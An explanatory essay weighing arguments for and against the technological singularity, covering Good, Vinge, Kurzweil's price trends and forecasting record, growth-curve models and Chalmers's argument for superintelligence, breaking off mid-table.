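# Is the technological singularity implausible? The main premises, the objections and the replies

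## What singularity claims say, and what calling them implausible can mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee or control. In most versions, the cause is the arrival of machines more intelligent than any human, which then design still better machines. Mathematicians proposed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, a science-fiction writer named and popularised it in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2005 an inventor made a well-known prediction of the year it would happen. Proponents think a singularity is likely, or at least possible soon. Sceptics call it implausible, but they mean different things by that. Some think it cannot happen, and some think it probably won't. Others say that nobody has given good reasons to expect it, or that the word "singularity" is too unclear to argue about.

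### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" seems to have entered the discussion through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend of twenty-five years, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long and mentions neither a date nor thinking machines. Because Ulam was paraphrasing, we cannot tell which of them chose the word. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann foresaw most of the political and military events of the Second World War, but then wrongly expected another calamity almost at once.

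The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

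Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared what lay beyond to the centre of a black hole (the passage is reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) said that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement.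 Vinge thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same date range and called a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. The range ends in 2030, so his prediction, unlike Good's, has not yet failed.

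The best-known date for the singularity is 2045, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can, and that by 2045 human intelligence will have increased a billion-fold as people merge with their machines. Kurzweil bases such dates on long-run trends in technology. Unlike Good, who described machines leaving people behind, he expects people to become part machine. The introduction to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* treats artificial superintelligence and the enhancement of human beings as two "very different scenarios" that share a name.

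### Three claims under one name

The most useful classification of singularity claims came from a proponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He complained that people were mixing up separate theories, and he distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim (Yudkowsky 2007).

**Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that people expect roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because technological advances speed up further advances. The strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

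Vinge's **event horizon** school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is completely unpredictable. The argument is that you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move, so only a superhuman mind could predict what another one will do.

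**The intelligence explosion** comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in this school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single improvement leads to a total of about ten, itself included, and the chain dies out. If each triggers 1.1, every round is a tenth larger than the one before, and the process continues until something outside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that the process reaches superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds, before it stops.

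The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, contradicts the event horizon claim that nobody can make forecasts about that period. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors should push progress above the old trend.

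The claims also depend on different evidence. A century of figures on the price of computation is relevant to accelerating change but provides little evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself. An intelligence explosion could begin after decades of disappointing progress. The event horizon doesn't require acceleration, because a single machine somewhat cleverer than any human would make the future hard to predict even if it never improved itself. Showing that technological progress has slowed since 1970 would therefore weaken Kurzweil's argument but barely affect Good's.

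The strong form of the event horizon claim is probably the weakest of the three. People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, as when a club player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that she will lose. Unpredictability is also too common to define a singularity by itself, since share prices and next month's weather are already unpredictable. Vinge made some guesses in 1993 about the period after the singularity, including human extinction, though in 2010 he conceded that people knew no more about that world than they had before.

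### The growth curves

"Accelerating" covers several kinds of growth, and much of the dispute turns on which kind is meant. One equation is enough to separate them:

dA/dt = cA^(1+k)

Here A is the level of technology, on the generous assumption that a single number can represent it, and dA/dt is its rate of increase per year. The constant c is the growth rate at the start, when A = 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^k, so k determines how that rate changes as technology improves. If k is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If k is below zero, the rate falls as A rises. If k is above zero, the rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic.

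The solution is A = e^(ct) for k = 0 and A = (1 − kct)^(−1/k) for any other k. Each curve in the table starts at A = 1, growing 5% a year. The last column is an S-curve, or logistic curve, given by dA/dt = cA(1 − A/L), with the ceiling L set at 100.

| Year | k = −0.5 | k = 0 (exponential) | k = 0.5 (hyperbolic) | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 |
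| 30 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite | 6.9 |

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it has no singular point. A forecaster who predicts a singularity from an exponential trend therefore has to say which level of A counts as one and why. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at t = 1/(kc), which is year 40 here. Its percentage growth rate rises with A, from 10% when A is 4 to 50% when A is 100.

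In the column for k = −0.5, the percentage growth rate halves over the forty years, yet A gains more each year than it did the year before. Someone living on that curve could truthfully say that technology is changing faster than it did in her grandparents' day, and so could someone on the exponential or hyperbolic curve. The everyday observation of faster change, which is the core of the accelerating-change school, is therefore consistent with both runaway growth and a falling growth rate.

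Early data on a trend contain very little information about where its ceiling is. For the first forty years, the S-curve is nearly the same as the exponential, and a researcher with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart. By year 100, the exponential has reached 148, while the S-curve has reached 60 and its growth is slowing.

Vinge's 1993 paper calls the singularity an "exponential runaway", but the process he describes is closer to hyperbolic growth, since he expects each generation of machines to produce the next in less time than the one before. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many redesigns fit into four years.

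They would not fit into four real years. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that the singularity is named after the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. An infinity in a formula is a sign that the formula has stopped describing its subject. Somewhere before year 40, a factor that the equation leaves out (energy, raw materials, the time a factory needs to make a chip) starts to matter. A sceptic who objects that nothing in the world is infinite is therefore right, but this refutes only proponents who take the infinity very literally. In the table, the hyperbolic curve rises 25-fold between year 20 and year 36, while the exponential a little more than doubles. Even if the equation held until year 36 and then failed completely, the people living through it would have seen something extraordinary. But a proponent cannot treat year 40 as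 the date of an event, because the model must already have failed by then.

### What a precise claim would have to contain

Grady Booch, a software engineer and Fellow at IBM, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the term is "sufficiently imprecise, filled with emotional and historic baggage" that rational discussion is hard. He also found the 2045 forecast alarmingly exact for an event that nobody has defined. Marcus published their conversation as *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*.

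Others have also noted that the term has several meanings. Danaylov (2012) compiled *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler calls the terminology ridiculous and its meanings contradictory, even though he thinks the rise of machine intelligence is imminent. In a Gizmodo debate, *Is it time to give up on the singularity?*, a firm believer in machine superintelligence said he preferred "Intelligence Explosion" and asked his opponent for a definition to make sure they were discussing the same thing.

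Marcus replied that Booch was not entirely defining his own terms either. Booch had just argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he considers equally loaded, was a few generations away, but a person cannot estimate when something will arrive if he has no way of recognising it. Vague words are common in forecasting, and forecasters usually deal with them by stipulating a meaning. Marcus did this by adopting a working definition of AGI (flexible, general intelligence, about as resourceful and reliable as a human being's) and arguing about the date on that basis.

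Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the singularity as an unprecedented radical discontinuity in human history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasting perhaps a decade at most, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This definition specifies a trigger and a duration, which most do not, but gives no measure of the discontinuity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, but a reader could take "fairly rapidly" to mean a weekend or thirty years. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge asked how long the transition would take and contrasted hard takeoffs with soft ones, which last for years and whose beginning and end people might still dispute.

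A more recent definition is much less demanding. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and his co-author describe a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This definition requires neither superintelligence nor unpredictability, so someone who thinks Vinge's forecast absurd could consistently believe that a singularity in this sense will happen.

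A claim that people could test would need at least the following:

- a quantity that is supposed to grow, and a way to measure it;
- the event that sets the growth off;
- the speed, as a doubling time or a curve, and how far it goes before it levels off;
- a date or a range of dates, with a probability;
- some observation that would count against it.

It also matters whether the claim is a forecast or a conditional. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, Vinge called his own claim "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to machines that are smarter. This conditional gives no date, so doubts about whether human-level machines are near don't count against it. The 2005–2030 window is a separate claim that needs its own support.

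Vinge did better than most at saying what would count against a singularity. In 1993 he described what people would see if none were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and the period would look like both a golden age and an end of progress. Readers can dispute his choice of signs, but including them makes the forecast testable. Without such signs, nobody could check the claims several technology executives made in 2026 that the singularity had already begun.

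### Four charges in one word

To call a singularity **impossible**, a critic needs a barrier that blocks every route to it. Vinge mentioned two candidates, the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds. Even if both are sound, they leave open another route on Vinge's list, the biological improvement of human brains. Searle's argument also concerns whether a computer running a program understands anything, and a machine that understood nothing might still design excellent chips. Physical limits do rule out infinite growth, but they don't show that growth must stop near the present level. Impossibility is the hardest of the charges to prove, and few careful sceptics rely on it. Booch, for example, thinks the mind is computable and expects someone to build an artificial one eventually.

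Calling a singularity **improbable** is a numerical claim, even when no numbers appear, and it needs a stated event, a date and some estimate. Sceptics can point out that the probabilities of successive steps multiply, so a story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a one-in-three chance of coming true. Proponents can reply that having several alternative routes raises the overall chance. Vinge argued in 2010 that the range of projects that might lead to a singularity was among the strongest reasons to expect one, and three independent routes with a 20% chance each do give a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. But most of Vinge's routes depend on the same hardware, so they would tend to fail together, and the true figure would be lower than this calculation gives. The date matters just as much, since a critic may reasonably give a singularity by 2030 a tiny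 probability and one by 2200 a substantial probability.

A critic who says the claim is **unsupported** has less to prove. She has to show only that the premises offered for it are doubtful or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them, and she doesn't need a forecast of her own. The philosopher David Thorstad argues partly in this way; according to a *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he finds the case for it surprisingly thin. This kind of criticism also establishes less, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Good's date was wrong, for example, which is a reason to distrust his sense of timing, but his reasoning about machines that design machines did not depend on the date. To get from "unsupported" to "improbable", the critic needs a further premise. The most natural one is that changes of this size are very rare, so anyone without strong evidence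 should start from a low probability. That seems a sensible place to start, but a proponent who thinks that farming and industry were changes of the same order will want to dispute it.

The charge that the claim is **badly defined** succeeds if no reasonable way of making it precise preserves what proponents care about, or if they switch meanings in the middle of an argument. For example, a writer might cite falling computer prices, which are evidence for accelerating change, and then conclude that the future is unknowable, which is the event horizon claim. Booch's complaint is hard to answer when it is directed at the word "singularity", but it has much less force against Good's argument, which he made without using the word. The charge also can't simply be added to the others, because someone who holds that the claim has no definite content can't call it improbable without first specifying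 one version of it.

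## The case from accelerating technological trends

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people expect too little change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He thought the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years. At a steady doubling, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil put the figure at 20,000 because he thought the doubling was itself speeding up. These totals are hard to check because progress has no unit of measurement. Most of his argument rests on the price of computation, which is much easier to check.

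### One technology takes over from another

Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns to any evolutionary process, including technology, which he treats as a continuation of biological evolution. People use the tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, so each stage arrives sooner. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave computer design as an example. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. As a technology gets cheaper, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil sees the same acceleration in a list of milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, though critics have attacked how he chose them.

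Any single method of computing eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve. Kurzweil claims that another method then takes over and the overall trend continues. He counts five methods: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 but thought the overall trend would continue. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argued that reaching the limits of one method creates pressure to find the next, as when engineers in the 1950s could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and researchers turned to the transistor.

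This is a fair answer to anyone who objects only that exponential trends always level off, since Kurzweil agrees that each method does. But his argument depends on a successor being ready every time. Four transitions are a small sample, and a strong need for a successor doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Developments after 2001 partly support him. His candidates for the sixth method included three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. According to *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of his price chart, the lead passed instead from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs) and then to chips specialised for neural networks. All of these are integrated circuits, which were his fifth method. The trend outlasted one way of designing chips, as he expected, but it continued through better use of the fifth method. If every new chip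 design counts as a new method, it is very hard to imagine a result that would refute him.

The law's scope has also changed. In 2001 Kurzweil applied it to "all of technology", but by 2010 he was restricting it to information technologies and complaining about critics who asked why razors didn't have ever more blades. The narrower law is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions. To argue for a singularity that transforms medicine and manufacturing, he now has to show that those fields are becoming information technologies, using some test other than their exponential growth.

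### The derivation

Kurzweil also gives a mathematical version. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge about how to build computers. He makes two assumptions, with C₁ and C₂ as constants:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. In the second, which he writes as an integral, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help people design better computers. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow at a constant percentage rate. This is ordinary exponential growth, the case k = 0 in the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+k).

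Kurzweil's data seemed to rise faster than that, so he added N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. New knowledge then arrives at the rate C₂NV, and the percentage growth rate of V becomes C₁C₂N, which rises in proportion to spending. If V grows 10% a year at the start and spending doubles every ten years, V grows 20% a year after ten years, 40% after twenty and 80% after thirty. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

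Kurzweil's printed solution contains an error. It has the form (a^t)^t, which equals a^(t²), a curve whose growth rate rises only linearly. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential, so his conclusion still holds. But even a double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that growth rates stay finite and that the singularity looks like a break only to people with our present abilities.

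The second equation is hard to believe for the early decades. If engineers designed the first computers on paper, computing power cannot have been driving the growth of knowledge between 1910 and 1950, yet Kurzweil's data show computing power growing rapidly and exponentially in those years. He could reply that knowledge grew with tools of every kind, and that V stands in for them. That is reasonable, but then much of his century of data is not evidence of a feedback loop in which computers help produce better computers.

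### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already published a model that does reach infinity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) uses the same loop but assumes that V = e^W, so each additional piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. He reasoned that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip that doubles the speed together give a fourfold gain.

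The table shows how much this choice matters. In every row, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = V), and only the assumed effect of knowledge on computing power differs. The first row is an addition to Moravec's cases.

| Computing power as a function of knowledge | k | Growth of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| V = √W | −1 | straight line |
| V = W (Kurzweil) | 0 | exponential |
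| V = W² | 0.5 | infinite at a finite date |
| V = e^W (Moravec's first model) | 1 | infinite at a finite date |

A feedback loop therefore does not guarantee acceleration. In the first row, computers still help to build better computers, but the benefit of additional knowledge shrinks so fast that computing power rises by the same amount every year. Proponents and sceptics disagree largely about which row describes the real world.

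Kurzweil's general remarks favour the bottom row. He wrote in his Edge entry that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", and he described V = C₁W as a conservative assumption. But Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. Under the weaker assumption V = W², his model still reached infinity in a finite time, but under V = W it did not.

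Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out which kinds of growth reach infinity in finite time. His equation amounts to dA/dt = cA^(1+k) with c = 1, so A becomes infinite at t = 1 when k = 1 but only at t = 100 when k = 0.01. When k is small, something outside the equation may intervene first. He also found that dA/dt = A(1 + log A) gives a double exponential, so growth can be a little faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

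Another result in Moravec's 1999 note weakens the evidence from price trends. For what he called "the old days", he assumed that people add to knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers. With V = e^W, this gives V = e^t, which is again ordinary exponential growth. A long exponential trend is therefore consistent both with a feedback loop and modest payoffs (Kurzweil's model) and with no feedback loop and large payoffs. These two explanations imply very different futures if computers take over the research.

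Moravec thought the most realistic model combined the two sources of knowledge, with dW/dt = 1 + V. In that model, computing power grows by factors of 2.8, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.7 in the first four of the last five units of time before it becomes infinite, and without limit in the fifth. To people living through the first three units, this would look like a steady exponential trend.

### A century of prices

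Kurzweil's evidence is the speed that $1,000 bought, after inflation, on 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He fitted a double exponential to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, this formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

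The chart leaves out most machines. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a presenter of a later version explained that the dots are roughly the price-performance leaders of their day. That choice is sensible for showing what the best technology could do, but the leaders are now a different kind of machine. A chip designed for neural networks comes near its rated speed only on suitable work, so part of the recent gain comes from specializing in a narrower range of tasks.

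Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's double exponential predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, but his own formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that the level reached in 2023 was about a hundredth of his forecast of 10¹⁶, even on Kurzweil's own data. In the 2024 book he describes the price chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth, whereas in 2010 he still called the growth doubly exponential.

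Other researchers also find that computing prices have fallen fast, but without steady acceleration. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an analysis by Sandberg and Bostrom in which progress slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up again. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new chip types and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

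| Series | Time for performance per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's data, 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil's data, 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Kurzweil's data, around 2001 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figure, from 2005 | about 1.4 years |
| AI Impacts, long-run average, instructions per second | 1.7 years |
| AI Impacts, long-run average, arithmetic operations per second | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
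| Kurzweil's fitted formula, 2023–2025 | 0.9 years |

These series differ in method, so small gaps between them mean little. Epoch AI averages over all the chips that buyers paid for, while Kurzweil uses only the leading ones. Growth in Epoch AI's series was also uneven. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. But none of the recent figures comes close to the pace that Kurzweil's formula requires.

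This helps sceptics less than it may seem to. Growth of 49% a year still gives a 2,900-fold gain in twenty years. Chip prices also omit other factors, including electricity, cooling and better software, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes. Software may matter more than chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of running AI models on standard tests, found that the price of a given level of performance on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of a fall that fast.

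Spending, which Kurzweil represents as N, has also grown very quickly. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on the chips it covers rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Most of the increase in computing power therefore came from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the continuing growth in computing power sold at 2.5 times a year. Kurzweil was right that people would invest heavily in a technology that was getting more useful. But he assumes that spending keeps growing exponentially, and it cannot grow faster than the world economy for long.

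### From cheap computation to 2029 and 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil as claiming that the law makes the singularity inevitable. The price trend alone cannot show that, and Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. To get from prices to his dates, he needs at least five more assumptions:

1. **The brain's computing power.** He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
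2. **A continuing price trend.** His formula has $1,000 buying that much computation around 2023. His figures after 2000 also assume that neural-network calculations cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones.
3. **Software.** In 2001 he thought the most promising way to get it was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design, eventually with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that nobody can yet build.
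4. **Progress past the human level.** He argues that a machine as intelligent as a person would "necessarily soar past" people, because machines can copy skills to one another, work faster and remember perfectly.
5. **A merger.** Unless people join with their machines, as he expects, there might be superhuman machines, but not the event that he calls the singularity.

The first assumption is crude, but even a large error in it would move the predicted date fairly little. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil thinks, ten more doublings are needed, which would add ten years at one doubling a year or seventeen at Epoch AI's rate.

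The second prediction has already failed. If $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, then at Epoch AI's rate it will not buy as many as the brain performs until about 2036. This does not rule out human-level AI by 2029, because a company could run the first such system on hardware costing a million times as much.

The third assumption has not turned out as Kurzweil expected. In his 2024 book, he attributes recent breakthroughs in AI to new algorithms and large amounts of data, and says the breakthroughs came sooner than even experts expected. His explanation does not involve copying a scanned brain. If his 2029 forecast comes true, it may do so without the cheap hardware or brain scans he used to support it. That would be good evidence for his judgement, but weaker evidence for the law of accelerating returns.

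Kurzweil's reasons for choosing 2045 also seem much less firm than the date itself, because the date depends on which level of computing power he picks, and he has named several. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of all human brains by about 2049. He has also said that human intelligence will grow a billion-fold by 2045. In the 2024 book, he expects people to gain "millions of times" the computational power of their biology, still by 2045. These statements don't all measure the same thing, but on his kind of curve a thousandfold difference in computing power shifts the date by ten to seventeen years.

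### His forecasting record

Kurzweil often points to his past predictions as evidence for his method. In a 2010 review, he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his supporters quote.

He graded his predictions generously. His "essentially correct" category includes predictions that he expected to come true a few years late, on the grounds that he had made them for decades rather than single years. He also counted as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins.

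Independent graders gave Kurzweil's predictions much lower marks than he did. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing his own predictions.

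His predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge only whether a statement was true in 2019, not how obvious or specific it was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. Even so, they rated only 24% of the predictions true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

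All of these percentages are imperfect measures of skill. Vague predictions can be marked right or wrong depending on how they are read. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses his 2005 forecast that computers would disappear by 2010, and argues that if it is read loosely enough to be true, it was already true in 2005. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in hardware, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the 172 statements amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. We also don't know how well other people would have done. Twenty-year forecasts are hard, and Kurzweil did write his down with dates. He also had some clear successes, including a forecast from the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which Deep Blue did in 1997.

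The independent gradings are more reliable than Kurzweil's own, since he had an obvious interest in the result. They suggest that his exact dates deserve little trust and that his forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach. That weakens his date for the singularity, which was forty years away when he published it. But many of his errors may be errors of timing, and showing only that his dates are ten or twenty years too early would just delay the predicted singularity to the 2050s or 2060s.

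The kinds of predictions Kurzweil gets wrong may be more informative than his overall accuracy. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded some of the predictions, thought Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. If that is right, his record gives more support to human-level AI around 2029, which depends mainly on software, than to a merger of brains and computers by 2045.

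## The case from machines that improve machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine better than people at designing machines, so it would still stand if the trends Kurzweil charts stopped. A critic has to show either that nobody will build that machine or that the improvements it leads to will dwindle.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive, because the biggest obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in 2012 in a second article with the same main title.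 By his count, about fifteen of the commentaries favoured the idea or leaned towards it and about ten were sceptical, seven of them wholeheartedly. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

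1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, within a few centuries. Chalmers qualifies every line with "absent defeaters", meaning "unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems". His paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, though the mouse comparison is too imprecise to be a measurement. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies who heard him present the argument complained that he refused to define any of the three terms. The time limits are very loose, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still think Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates absurd.

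Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts obey physical laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to simulate such a system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside Searle's doubts about whether the simulation would understand anything. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can imitate, engineers could try to build a machine that uses the same processes.

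Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. A commentary by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened this argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, anyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve must live on one of them, so our existence doesn't show that it was easy. Chalmers thought the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses was some evidence that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, but he agreed to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

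Chalmers conceded much less to the commentators who said that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. He replied that engineers could put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. That is a fair answer, though Chalmers allowed roughly an extra century for this work. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, in which case a superintelligence could belong to it too.

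The step from human-level AI to AI+, which exceeds the human level, depends on how people build the AI. Biological reproduction yields human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses just by getting better at reproducing. Developers who reach the human level through machine learning, however, can probably improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. A sceptic would have to believe that improvement runs out exactly at the human level, which would be a strange coincidence. This argument fits awkwardly with Chalmers's best reason for expecting AI, which is brain simulation, because he admits that simulating a brain more accurately won't make it more intelligent. He has to add that simulated researchers, running fast or in large numbers, would help to find a method that can produce greater intelligence.

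### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people, at level 1, can build a machine at level 1.1. This machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so if the thesis is true, it can build one that is 10% more intelligent than the best they could build, at level 1.21, and so on.

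The table compares this with two ways the thesis could fail. In the third column, each gain is half the previous one, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. In the last column, which is not one of his examples, the gains shrink more slowly.

| Generation | Gains of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
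| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
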